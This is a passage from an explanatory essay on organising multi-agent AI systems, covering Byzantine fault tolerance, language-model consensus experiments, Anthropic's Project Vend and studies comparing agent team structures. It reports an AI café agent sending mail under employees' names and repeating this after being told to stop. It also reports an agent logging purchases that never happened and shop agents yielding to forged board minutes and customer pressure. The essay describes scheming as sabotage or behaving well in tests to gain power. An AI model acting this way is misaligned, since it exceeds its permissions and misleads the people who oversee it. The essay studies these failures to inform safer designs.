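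Distributing the calculation weakens the guarantee. With an honest central office, A does best by telling the truth whatever the other networks do, whereas in Shneidman and Parkes's system, following the rules is best for A if the others follow them too. The proof also assumes that the networks don't collude. If X, A and B all recorded a payment of 1 for C, which is not X's neighbour, their fingerprints for X's tables would match and the bank would not detect the collusion.

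The bank has less power than a central office would, because it compares results without calculating routes or prices. It still decides when traffic may start and whom to fine. Shneidman and Parkes left open how the networks could run the bank themselves. They also assumed that every network wants the calculation to finish. A network that only wanted to cause damage could send the bank a false fingerprint every time, and the calculation would never end.

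## Byzantine agreement: deciding together when some agents lie

Shneidman and Parkes's safeguards rely on self-interest, which may not restrain an agent that has malfunctioned or been taken over by an attacker. A *Byzantine fault* is a failure in which an agent may do anything, including telling different agents different things. This is harder to handle than a crash, because a crashed agent only stops responding.

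The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which uses a story to describe unreliable computer components. Several divisions of a Byzantine army surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

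### One traitor among three

Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander or Lieutenant 2 is lying, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which.

If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the loyal commander ordered an attack, so Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, he sent "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

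A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he heard. If one lieutenant is a traitor, the other two each hear the true order twice. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they end up with the same three orders and the same majority.

In general, coping with $f$ traitors takes at least $3f+1$ generals. To see why, suppose that six generals could cope with two traitors. Three generals could then each simulate two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the simulated generals, so the three could cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

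Lamport and colleagues also gave a method that works with $3f+1$ generals, but each extra traitor requires another round of relaying messages. Four generals with one traitor send 9 messages, seven with two traitors send 156, and ten with three send 3,609.

Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent a retreat order, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs both orders by comparing them. Loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are, provided that they can tell when a message is missing. Agents on the Internet can't tell whether a message is missing or just slow.

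*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why the $3f+1$ bound returns, even with signatures, when agents can't tell a slow agent from a faulty one. If $f$ of the $n$ agents may be faulty, the group can't wait for more than $n-f$ answers, because the faulty agents may never reply. But the missing answers may belong to honest agents that are slow, so up to $f$ of the answers received may be false. The honest answers must still outnumber the false ones, so $n-2f > f$, or $n > 3f$.

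### Why any two quorums share an honest agent

Suppose four servers keep copies of a company's payment records, and one of them may be faulty. They have to agree on whether payment number 17 goes to supplier P or supplier Q. A *quorum* is the number of agents that must agree before a decision counts, and here it is three.

If three servers backed P and three backed Q, at least two servers would have backed both, because $3+3-4=2$. One of those two may be the liar, but the other is honest and votes only once for each payment, so the servers can't approve both suppliers. With $3f+1$ agents, the quorum is $2f+1$, and any two quorums share at least $f+1$ agents.

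With a quorum of three, the liar cannot cause conflicting payments or block payments on its own. A quorum of two would be too small, since two servers could pay P while the other two paid Q. A quorum of four would let the liar block every payment by staying silent.

### A leader the others can replace

Castro and Liskov used quorums to build a file server that runs as several copies on different machines. One copy is the leader. With four servers (a leader L and three others, A, B and C), a payment request goes through these steps:

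1. L gives the request a number, say 17, and sends this proposal to the others.
2. A, B and C each check that they haven't accepted a different request as number 17, and tell all the others that they accept this one. A server that has the leader's proposal and two matching acceptances has evidence of a quorum.
3. That server then tells the others that it is ready to commit. Once it has three such messages, counting its own, it carries out the request.
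4. Each server replies to the customer, who trusts the result when two replies match, because at most one server is lying.

The first round of confirmation prevents L from getting two different requests approved as number 17. If L tells A and B that the payment goes to P and tells C that it goes to Q, only P can reach a quorum. The second round preserves the decision if the leader changes. After the first round, A might be the only honest server that has seen a quorum for P. After three commit messages, at least two honest servers have seen it, and any three servers that install a new leader must include at least one of them.

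Each server starts a timer when it receives a request and votes to replace the leader if the timer runs out before the request is executed. L can't avoid this by ignoring a customer, because a customer who gets no reply sends the request to all the servers. The next leader comes from a fixed rotation, so at most $f$ faulty leaders can serve in a row. The new leader has to show the signed votes for the change. These votes also list the requests that had reached a quorum, and the other servers check that the new leader carries those requests over. A single liar can't remove a good leader, because that takes at least two votes.

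A leader can therefore make a group efficient without dominating it, if the others must confirm its proposals and can remove it. L saves the servers from reconciling four competing proposals, but it can't make a payment without the agreement of two others. It still has some power over the order of requests. If two valid purchases compete for the last €1,000 in the budget, the one L numbers first gets the money, and the others have no reason to object.

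Byzantine agreement slows some systems much more than others. Castro and Liskov's file server was only 3 per cent slower than an ordinary one, but they measured this while nothing was failing, and their prototype could not yet replace its leader. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) applies Byzantine agreement to a registry that controls which AI agents may contact each other. The protected registry handled about 1 per cent as many of the most common requests as the unprotected one.

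### Who counts as an agent

The $3f+1$ bound applies to the number of agents, regardless of who owns them. Three honest servers can still reach agreement when an attacker controls a fourth. But if the attacker registers three more, it controls four of the seven servers, and seven servers can tolerate only two liars. This is the Sybil attack again, and here it can give the attacker control over decisions as well as money.

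Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. A company that runs all its own servers can easily act as that authority. In an open network, the authority would have a lot of power, because it would decide who may vote.

Many open networks instead weight votes by a limited resource. In Bitcoin, a participant's chance of adding the next batch of payments to the shared record is proportional to the computing work it does. Other networks use *stake*, currency that participants deposit and can lose if they cheat. A participant gains no advantage by posing as ten agents, because it has to divide its computing power or stake among them. Spawn's programs faced the same limit when they had to divide their money among their subprograms.

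But voting power now depends on wealth, and it can concentrate again. Bitcoin miners (the participants who do the computing work) often join pools for a steadier income, and the pool's operator usually decides which payments the pool processes. In June 2014, the pool GHash.IO briefly had more than half of Bitcoin's computing power. A pool with a lasting majority could shut out other miners and reverse its own recent payments. Many miners moved to other pools, and GHash.IO's share fell.

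### Language models trying to agree on a number

Castro and Liskov's servers follow a fixed program, whereas language models may not follow a procedure reliably even when trying to cooperate. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any other. In every round, each agent proposed and justified a number, then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if, within 50 rounds, all honest agents settled on a number that one of them had started with.

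In Berdoz and colleagues' experiments, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without liars succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Just warning the agents that there might be liars lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. When the researchers added real liars, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number.

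Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried a similar game with 15 honest agents, enough in theory to tolerate up to seven liars. The agents ran on a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B. In one test, with zero, two or four liars, they agreed in only 11 of 30 runs. When Anand and Pappas added a filter that removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before passing the rest to the model, the agents agreed in all 30 runs.

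This is a good argument for leaving the agreement rule to ordinary code. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the liars had instructions to push towards the extremes, and the filter removes extreme values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar who stayed within the honest range could evade the filter. The models in both studies are also far behind current ones.

More surprisingly, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups answered correctly even when six out of seven agents were faulty. Their method gives more weight to confident answers, using either the confidence an agent states or an estimate from the model's internal activity. This doesn't refute the $3f+1$ bound, which applies when liars can do whatever causes the most damage. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that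 the method assumes faulty agents report their confidence honestly. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen so that strong models would do well and weak ones badly.

### The same decision, right or wrong

A Byzantine agreement protocol guarantees that all honest agents reach the same decision, but not that the decision is good. This matters less for a file server, because every honest copy runs the same program and calculates the same result. Language models that judge whether a payment is wise have no such program, and several honest models can be wrong at the same time.

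*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that check changes to a company's computer systems. An operator requests permission for an account to change live systems, although granting it would break a security rule. Every agent reads the same evidence, votes once and signs its vote, and a quorum approves the request. The protocol has worked correctly, but the decision is wrong. With four agents and a quorum of three, one liar can get the request approved if two honest agents make the same mistake, which is more likely if they share a model.

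A quorum can still improve decisions when its members make different mistakes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) tested a varied group of AI agents on simulated infrastructure changes. The group approved 0.3 per cent of unsafe changes, while a single agent approved 18.5 per cent. These figures exclude ambiguous cases, where a second opinion would presumably matter most.

In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) measured agreement and accuracy separately, using six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. In one task, six agents had to work out how many staff a company needed. Each knew a different fact, but two of the facts described the same contract in different units, and a third cancelled a contract that a fourth had added. The agents exchanged estimates for ten rounds, and the group's answer was the median. Gao included no liars and did not tell the agents to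 agree.

| What agents shared | Runs | Accurate and agreed | Accurate, no agreement | Agreed, but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates and explanations | 240 | 92 | 72 | 8 |
| Estimates only | 240 | 1 | 1 | 37 |

When agents shared only their estimates, nearly all the groups that agreed were wrong. Explanations helped a great deal, presumably because the agents could then spot the duplicate and the cancellation. Even so, 72 groups had an accurate median while their members still disagreed. A system that required agreement would have rejected those answers.

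Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from causing a "bad plan", but they found that term hard to define and didn't try to. They argued that in a majority vote, traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This argument may be reasonable for battle plans but is less convincing for questions of fact.

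Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found a flaw in their own protocol, which certifies verdicts on claims. Eight honest agents split 5–3 in favour of "insufficient evidence", and two liars voted "supported" to create a tie. The published tie-breaking rule favoured "supported", so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict with five valid signatures. They fixed this with four lines of code that refuse to certify a tie.

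A leader can also win approval for a mediocre answer when better ones exist, because the others only vote on whether its answer is good enough. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, removed the leader. In their system, worker agents all answer the question, evaluator agents score every answer, and the answer with the highest combined score wins. The system combines scores with a kind of median, so a few extreme scores have little effect. It got 71 of 100 exam questions right, compared with 64 for a leader that needs two thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. But Jo and Park only simulated these leaders, and assumed they always proposed the worst answer that could still win the vote.

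Without a leader, the evaluators have the power to choose the answer. In one example, Jo and Park added dishonest evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose a dishonest worker's answer that those evaluators were promoting.

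## Project Vend: an AI manager supervising an AI shopkeeper

Most companies appoint a manager to approve important payments rather than have staff vote on every payment. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tried this arrangement with AI as both manager and shopkeeper.

The business was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which the company set up with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses. At first a single agent, Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the shop had lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, and it sold tungsten cubes, a fad among the staff, for less than it had paid. When someone asked why it offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off even though they made up 99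 per cent of its customers, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes. It was offering them again within days.

### More approvals than refusals

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. Andon Labs' founders say in an interview, Latent Space's *Reality*, that they told Seymour to put profit first because Claudius didn't. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it. Seymour wrote in one message that "all financial decisions require CEO approval".

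The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than a hundred, so it must have approved over 800.

Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled. A 20 per cent discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a refund costs the full $10. The fall in discounts doesn't show that the shop became stricter overall, and we can't tell from Anthropic's ratios whether the total it gave away rose or fell.

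The shop did begin to make money, though Anthropic suspects this happened in spite of Seymour. The company had also moved Claudius to newer models and given it better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and the staff were getting tired of haggling. Because these changes happened in the same months, Project Vend doesn't show how much effect the manager had. Benchmark comparisons of teams with and without a supervisor are better suited to measuring that.

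The founders' account of the approvals is more informative than the totals. Seymour started out strict. Claudius would then explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour would allow an exception, and after more messages the two agents would hold the same view. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, guesses that both models were still helpful assistants underneath, whatever their instructions. After hours of conversation, most of the text in front of each model came from the other one, and this brought them back to their trained habits. Sometimes they wrote to each other all night, and one such exchange ended in messages about "eternal transcendence". (Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.)

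Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Requiring a second agent to approve discounts adds little protection when that agent makes the same mistakes as the first. The rule did formally divide control between the two agents, and it would count as joint action by the measure that Chen and colleagues used for coding assistants.

### An election and a forged board meeting

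Seymour's position was in doubt before it started work, while Claudius was running a staff vote on the new chief executive's name. According to the founders, one employee persuaded Claudius that Apple's chief executive had voted on behalf of every Apple employee, and his suggestion received 164,000 votes. Another claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg", a name proposed by a colleague called Mihir. The same employee then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive.

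Anthropic writes that the project's overseers had to take control back from him, while the founders recall that he resigned the next day. A very crude Sybil attack had decided the vote. It worked because Claudius, which ended up choosing its own future boss, counted the votes without checking any of them.

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a more deliberate attack. Anthropic had invited the newspaper's journalists to test a similar shop in their newsroom. In the first version, Claudius ran the shop alone on an older model, gave away nearly all its stock and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to a newer model and added Seymour. Seymour ended the free offers, and for a while Claudius refused to cut prices.

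Then the reporter Katherine Long produced a fake document to show that the business existed partly to spread fun among the newspaper's employees. She added forged minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes looked fabricated. Seymour replied that its authority stood until someone proved otherwise, and demanded that one of four named colleagues confirm the meeting. After discussing the minutes with Claudius, Seymour accepted them, and everything became free again.

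Both agents had recognised the problem, but both gave in. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought that Claudius might have lost track of its goals and rules because its conversation history kept growing. Asking for confirmation was also a weak test, since any of the four colleagues could have joined in the joke.

A sturdier design would have ordinary code accept changes to the manager's powers only from the operators' own account, so that nothing said in conversation could change them. Long's minutes would then have had no effect, however convincing Seymour found them. The policy layer described at the start, in which new rules need two people's signatures, works on this principle.

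### What the manager could not see

Claudius dealt with the customers, and Seymour depended on Claudius for information about them. Economists study relationships like this in *principal-agent theory*, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to supervisor agents and their subagents. Problems arise when the agent knows something the principal doesn't and also has different goals. The *agency loss* is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets.

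Economists distinguish two versions of the problem. In *hidden action*, or moral hazard, the principal can't see what the agent does once hired. For example, an employee may work slowly when nobody is watching. In *hidden information*, or adverse selection, the agent conceals something about itself or its goods before the deal, as when a seller knows that a used car is defective.

Rauba and colleagues use this distinction to classify *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. A model that secretly sabotages its current task is taking a hidden action. One that behaves well in tests so that people will trust it with more power later is hiding information about what kind of model it is.

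A supervisor may not be able to remove the problem by reading everything. Each subagent works from its own text, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Language models also tend to overlook details in very long texts. A supervisor that repeated every step of the work would gain nothing by delegating it.

Nothing in Project Vend suggests that Claudius was scheming. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified goal can cause similar damage. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and its training favoured pleasing whoever was writing to it.

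Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over decisions) explains part of what followed. Seymour had the formal authority to refuse any discount, but like the uninformed principal in their model, it seems to have lacked the information to judge most requests. That left the real authority with Claudius, and some of it probably passed to the customers, because Claudius could only repeat what they told it.

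But an uninformed superior should approve recommendations only if they are good on average. Suppose a $10 refund keeps a customer who will bring in another $40 of profit if the complaint is genuine, and otherwise loses the shop $10. A manager who can't tell which complaints are genuine should approve all refunds if more than a quarter of them are, and otherwise refuse them all. With customers who were testing how much they could get for free, refusing would often have been the better policy. Ignorance therefore explains why Seymour relied on Claudius, but their shared training is a more likely cause of its approving eight requests out of nine.

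### Paying for effort

The textbook remedy for hidden action is to pay for results, which Rauba and colleagues illustrate with a gold mine. The owner can't see whether the miner works hard, but can see how much gold the mine produces. A good outcome is worth $2,000 and a bad one $500. Hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $10 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 1/3 to 2/3.

With a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing by working hard, so he doesn't. The owner therefore pays the lowest possible wage, here zero, and can expect

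$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 2000 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 500 = 1000.$$

Now let the owner pay a bonus $b$ for a good outcome and nothing for a bad one. The miner can expect $\tfrac{2}{3}b - 10$ if he works hard and $\tfrac{1}{3}b$ if he doesn't. Hard work is at least as attractive when

$$\tfrac{2}{3}b - 10 \geq \tfrac{1}{3}b, \quad\text{or}\quad b \geq 30.$$

Hard work raises the expected output to $1,500. A bonus of $30, paid two times in three, costs $20 on average and leaves the owner with $1,480. (Rauba and colleagues set the bonus at $100, but with these payoffs $30 is enough.)

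If the owner could watch the miner, she could pay him $10 for his effort and keep $1,490. The agency loss is therefore $490 under a fixed wage and $10 with the bonus. The bonus still leaves a $10 loss because the miner's pay can't fall below zero. If he had to pay a $10 fine after a bad outcome and received $20 after a good one, his average pay would be $10, just enough to cover his effort, and the agency loss would be zero.

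It is unclear how such incentives would affect Claudius. The miner responds to $30 because he can spend it and because digging tires him, but Claudius had no wages and no savings from which to pay a fine. A promised bonus would have been one more sentence in its instructions, and the effect would have depended on its training. Seymour's targets were the closest thing to an incentive scheme, but Anthropic mentions no reward for meeting them. A target of 100 sales a week might even encourage a shopkeeper to set prices too low.

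Claudius answered messages at all hours, so lack of effort wasn't the problem either. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made bad deals because its training to be helpful led it to act like a friend who wants to be nice.

Rauba and colleagues reply to such doubts that developers train language models to optimise an objective, so the economist's picture of a self-interested maximiser may fit them better than it fits people. This is only partly convincing, because a reward during training changes how a model tends to behave, whereas a bonus is an offer to an agent whose wishes are already settled. After the first phase, Anthropic suggested training models with rewards for sound business decisions, but that would be closer to changing the shopkeeper's character than to paying it. Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a "contract" with a language model is. They also doubt that training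 rewards alone will solve the problem, since models have developed unwanted goals despite them.

### Procedures and separate jobs

A mechanism can also work without payments, by limiting what an agent may do, so the agent doesn't have to want money. This fits Anthropic's view of what helped most, and the company concluded that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters". When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had previouslyitself named a low price and an optimistic delivery date immediately. In the second phase, its instructions required it to look up both first. Prices rose and waiting times grew longer, but they were now realistic. A new tool also let Claudius collect payment before it ordered, so customers couldn't leave it to pay for the product.

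A specialist colleague also helped more than the manager did. An agent called Clothius took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes this success partly to the clear separation of jobs, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius didn't have to approve Claudius's decisions, so the arrangement divided the work without giving either agent a check on the other.

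The advantage of a fixed procedure is clearest when an agent sees nothing to question. One employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price agreed in advance. Seymour responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents each, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Neither agent noticed that American law has banned such contracts for onions since 1958 until another employee told them.

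The onion contract evidently fell within both agents' "zone of indifference". Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and instructions set the limits of this zone for current models, which comply with anything that breaks no firm rule. A manager that runs on the same model is likely to have much the same zone. Requiring a legal check before any unusual contract would not depend on either agent becoming suspicious.

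In aviation, an *authority gradient* is a gap in rank or ability so large that it hinders communication. A co-pilot may not dare to correct the captain, and the captain may give vague orders because he overestimates what the co-pilot knows. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar trouble with language models, which tend to agree with whoever instructs them.

In Project Vend, the authority gradient was arguably too shallow. Claudius spoke up easily, which helped when it reported the forged minutes but cost the business money when it pleaded on customers' behalf. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a steeper gradient for actions that nobody can undo. By that principle, Claudius could set the price of crisps alone, since it can change the price later, but should need firm approval from someone else to order a live fish like the one it bought for the newsroom.

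### From a fridge to shops and cafés

Andon Labs still uses both agents. The founders say that with newer models, Claudius is less likely to quote low prices and needs less supervision. The two agents now split the work instead, with Seymour taking on new projects and Claudius handling the daily requests.

This hasn't removed every conflict. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy something because Seymour would buy it, but Claudius had already begun the purchase and read the message too late. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders. An order in a chat channel can't stop a purchase already under way. Requiring agents to reserve an item on a shared list before buying it would prevent this without giving either one more authority.

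The company has also moved on to larger businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that a lead agent runs each of its shops and cafés through subagents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. He also describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that claimed the backing of senior staff. This is encouraging because the earlier newsroom had succeeded with forged minutes.

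Volume was a bigger problem for Vendo than fraud. When dozens of requests arrived together, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. A supervisor that relied on Vendo's notes would have believed those items had been bought, even though Vendo had no apparent reason to deceive anyone.

In management research, the *span of control* is the number of subordinates one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues expect it to depend on the task, with critical work needing closer and more expensive supervision. When the manager is a language model, the number of subordinates may be a poor measure of its workload. Seymour managed only a small shop's agents, yet it handled more than 900 requests for leniency.

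Closer supervision would also add to running costs, which some of these businesses already can't cover. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that Andon Labs' café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running Mona, the agent in charge, costs at least as much as the café takes in.

Mona is also a clear case of hidden action. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After someone told it to stop, it did so again under another employee's name. Forbidding an action has limited effect if the agent can still take it unobserved. A mail system that kept Mona from changing the sender's name would have prevented the second attempt.

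*Andon Labs*, the start-up's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". The company still keeps people in the loop when a job is at stake. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna, the agent in charge of the company's San Francisco shop, wrote an attendance policy and then forgot about it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

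Andon Labs, which formally employs the shop's staff, had both the right to decide and the facts, so it was in a much better position than Seymour to refuse. That required a human to look into a single employee's attendance, which a company with hundreds of such shops might not be able to do every time.

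## A controlled comparison of five ways to organise language-model agents

Kim and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of having a manager, which Project Vend couldn't do. They kept the tasks, tools and instructions the same and changed only the model and how the agents were organised. Their study first appeared in December 2025 and has since grown from 180 to 260 test combinations. The journal version has a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

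### How the teams worked

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. The single agent could take up to ten steps on a task. Each team had three agents, plus a supervisor in the centralised and hybrid versions. In the centralised team, the supervisor ran up to five rounds, and each subagent took three steps per round. The decentralised agents debated for three rounds of three steps each and then chose an answer by consensus.

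The comparison used six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers or automatic tests. Four of the benchmarks had 50 to 100 tasks each, but the two on programming and command-line work had only 20. The comparison tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Every arrangement was supposed to have the same computing budget, about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn. A centralised team took 27.7, which leaves about 170, and the team uses some of those for messages. The overheads of 58 to 515 per cent mentioned at the start are the extra turns that teams needed.

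The matching seems to have been loose, though, which if anything favoured the teams. The step limits were 10 for a single agent, 27 for a decentralised team and 45 for the subagents of a centralised one. The single agent and the centralised team had nearly equal success rates, but the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens in total.

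### From 81 per cent better to 70 per cent worse

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative difference from it for each of three kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
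| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The largest gain, 80.8 per cent, was in financial analysis, where centralised teams answered 63.1 per cent of the questions correctly. Hybrid teams gained 73 per cent in financial analysis but lost 39 per cent in planning. Independent teams succeeded at planning only 17 per cent of the time. Decentralised teams improved by 9.2 per cent in web research, which is only three percentage points.

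Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes by how well each task can be divided among agents. For a question about a merger, one subagent can search the news while another searches the company's official filings and a third examines the effects on its operations. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in a grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful.

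### The 45 per cent rule

Kim and colleagues also found that teams help less when a single agent is already good at the task. Of the 20 software bugs, GPT-5 nano solved 1 alone and 7 in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 alone and only 10 in a centralised team. They estimated that teams stop helping once a single agent's success rate reaches about 45 per cent.

This number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

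$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent. But the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the turning point could easily lie elsewhere. The 0.236 also loses its statistical significance once the analysis allows for the fact that results from the same benchmark are related. Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the term that survives their strictest checks only says that success rates are higher on tasks where a single agent does well. It doesn't say whether more agents help.

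The full regression explains 37.3 per cent of the variation in results it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R-squared of 0.373). A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explains 36.0 per cent, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated add very little. In Kim and colleagues' January 2026 summary, which covered four benchmarks, the full regression explained 51.3 per cent.

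The regression correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the held-out cases. It did worse on three newer models in web research, where it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid team would be best.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The study's most striking safety claim is about *error amplification*, which the January summary describes as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Kim and colleagues report factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised, compared with 1 for a single agent.

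Independent teams failed 63.0 per cent of the time, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed 53.4 per cent of the time. Independent teams could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers, because even a team that always failed would have less than twice the single agents' failure rate.

Kim and colleagues derived the larger figures by analysing the tokens in the agents' execution records to estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures between agents. This is an odd measure for independent agents, which don't coordinate at all, and the same study lists their rate of coordination failures as zero. The ranking may still be informative, but the factors are a poor guide to how often a user would get a wrong answer.

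Error amplification also doesn't predict success in the regression. Its own term has a p-value of 0.658, so an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about two times in three if amplification had no effect. Kim and colleagues found some sign that amplification matters more on tasks where single agents do well. But they assigned each arrangement a single amplification factor for all tasks, and with only five arrangements, no regression can separate amplification from the other differences between them.

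### A checkpoint is also a bottleneck

The error rates are more direct evidence that checking helps. In 24.1 per cent of cases, agents in independent teams left out a fact they had already established, compared with 11.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 8.3 per cent in centralised ones. Contradictions followed the same order, at 16.8, 11.5 and 9.1 per cent. A supervisor that reads all the reports before combining them can notice when two disagree, and so can peers when they debate, but independent agents can't.

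An example with invented numbers shows how a supervisor can help or harm. Suppose three subagents each make a serious mistake 10 per cent of the time, and any one mistake spoils the result. Without checks, $1 - 0.9^3$ or 27 per cent of results are spoiled. If a supervisor catches three quarters of the mistakes, this falls to 7 per cent. But the supervisor can also make mistakes, and no one checks those. If it spoils 5 per cent of the results, the total rises to 12 per cent, and if it spoils more than about 21 per cent, the company would be better off without it.

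The supervisor is both a single point of failure and a bottleneck, because the other agents wait while it reads every report. *Language model teams as distributed systems*, by Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), found that centralised and decentralised teams are vulnerable in different ways, as the theory of computer networks predicts.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, describe such a bottleneck in detail. They tested the 45 per cent rule in customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. In their centralised team, only the supervisor talked to the customer, only a database agent could look up or change records, and a third agent advised on company policy. The supervisor planned the work but couldn't see the definitions of the database agent's tools. As a result, of the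 supervisor's orders to change records, the database agent carried out only a quarter exactly as written, and 13 per cent named a tool that didn't exist.

The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. In two of these combinations, the single agent scored well below 45 per cent, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower. A third of the team's conversations reached their token limit before finishing. Removing the limit let the team catch up in one of the two cases, but it then used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent.

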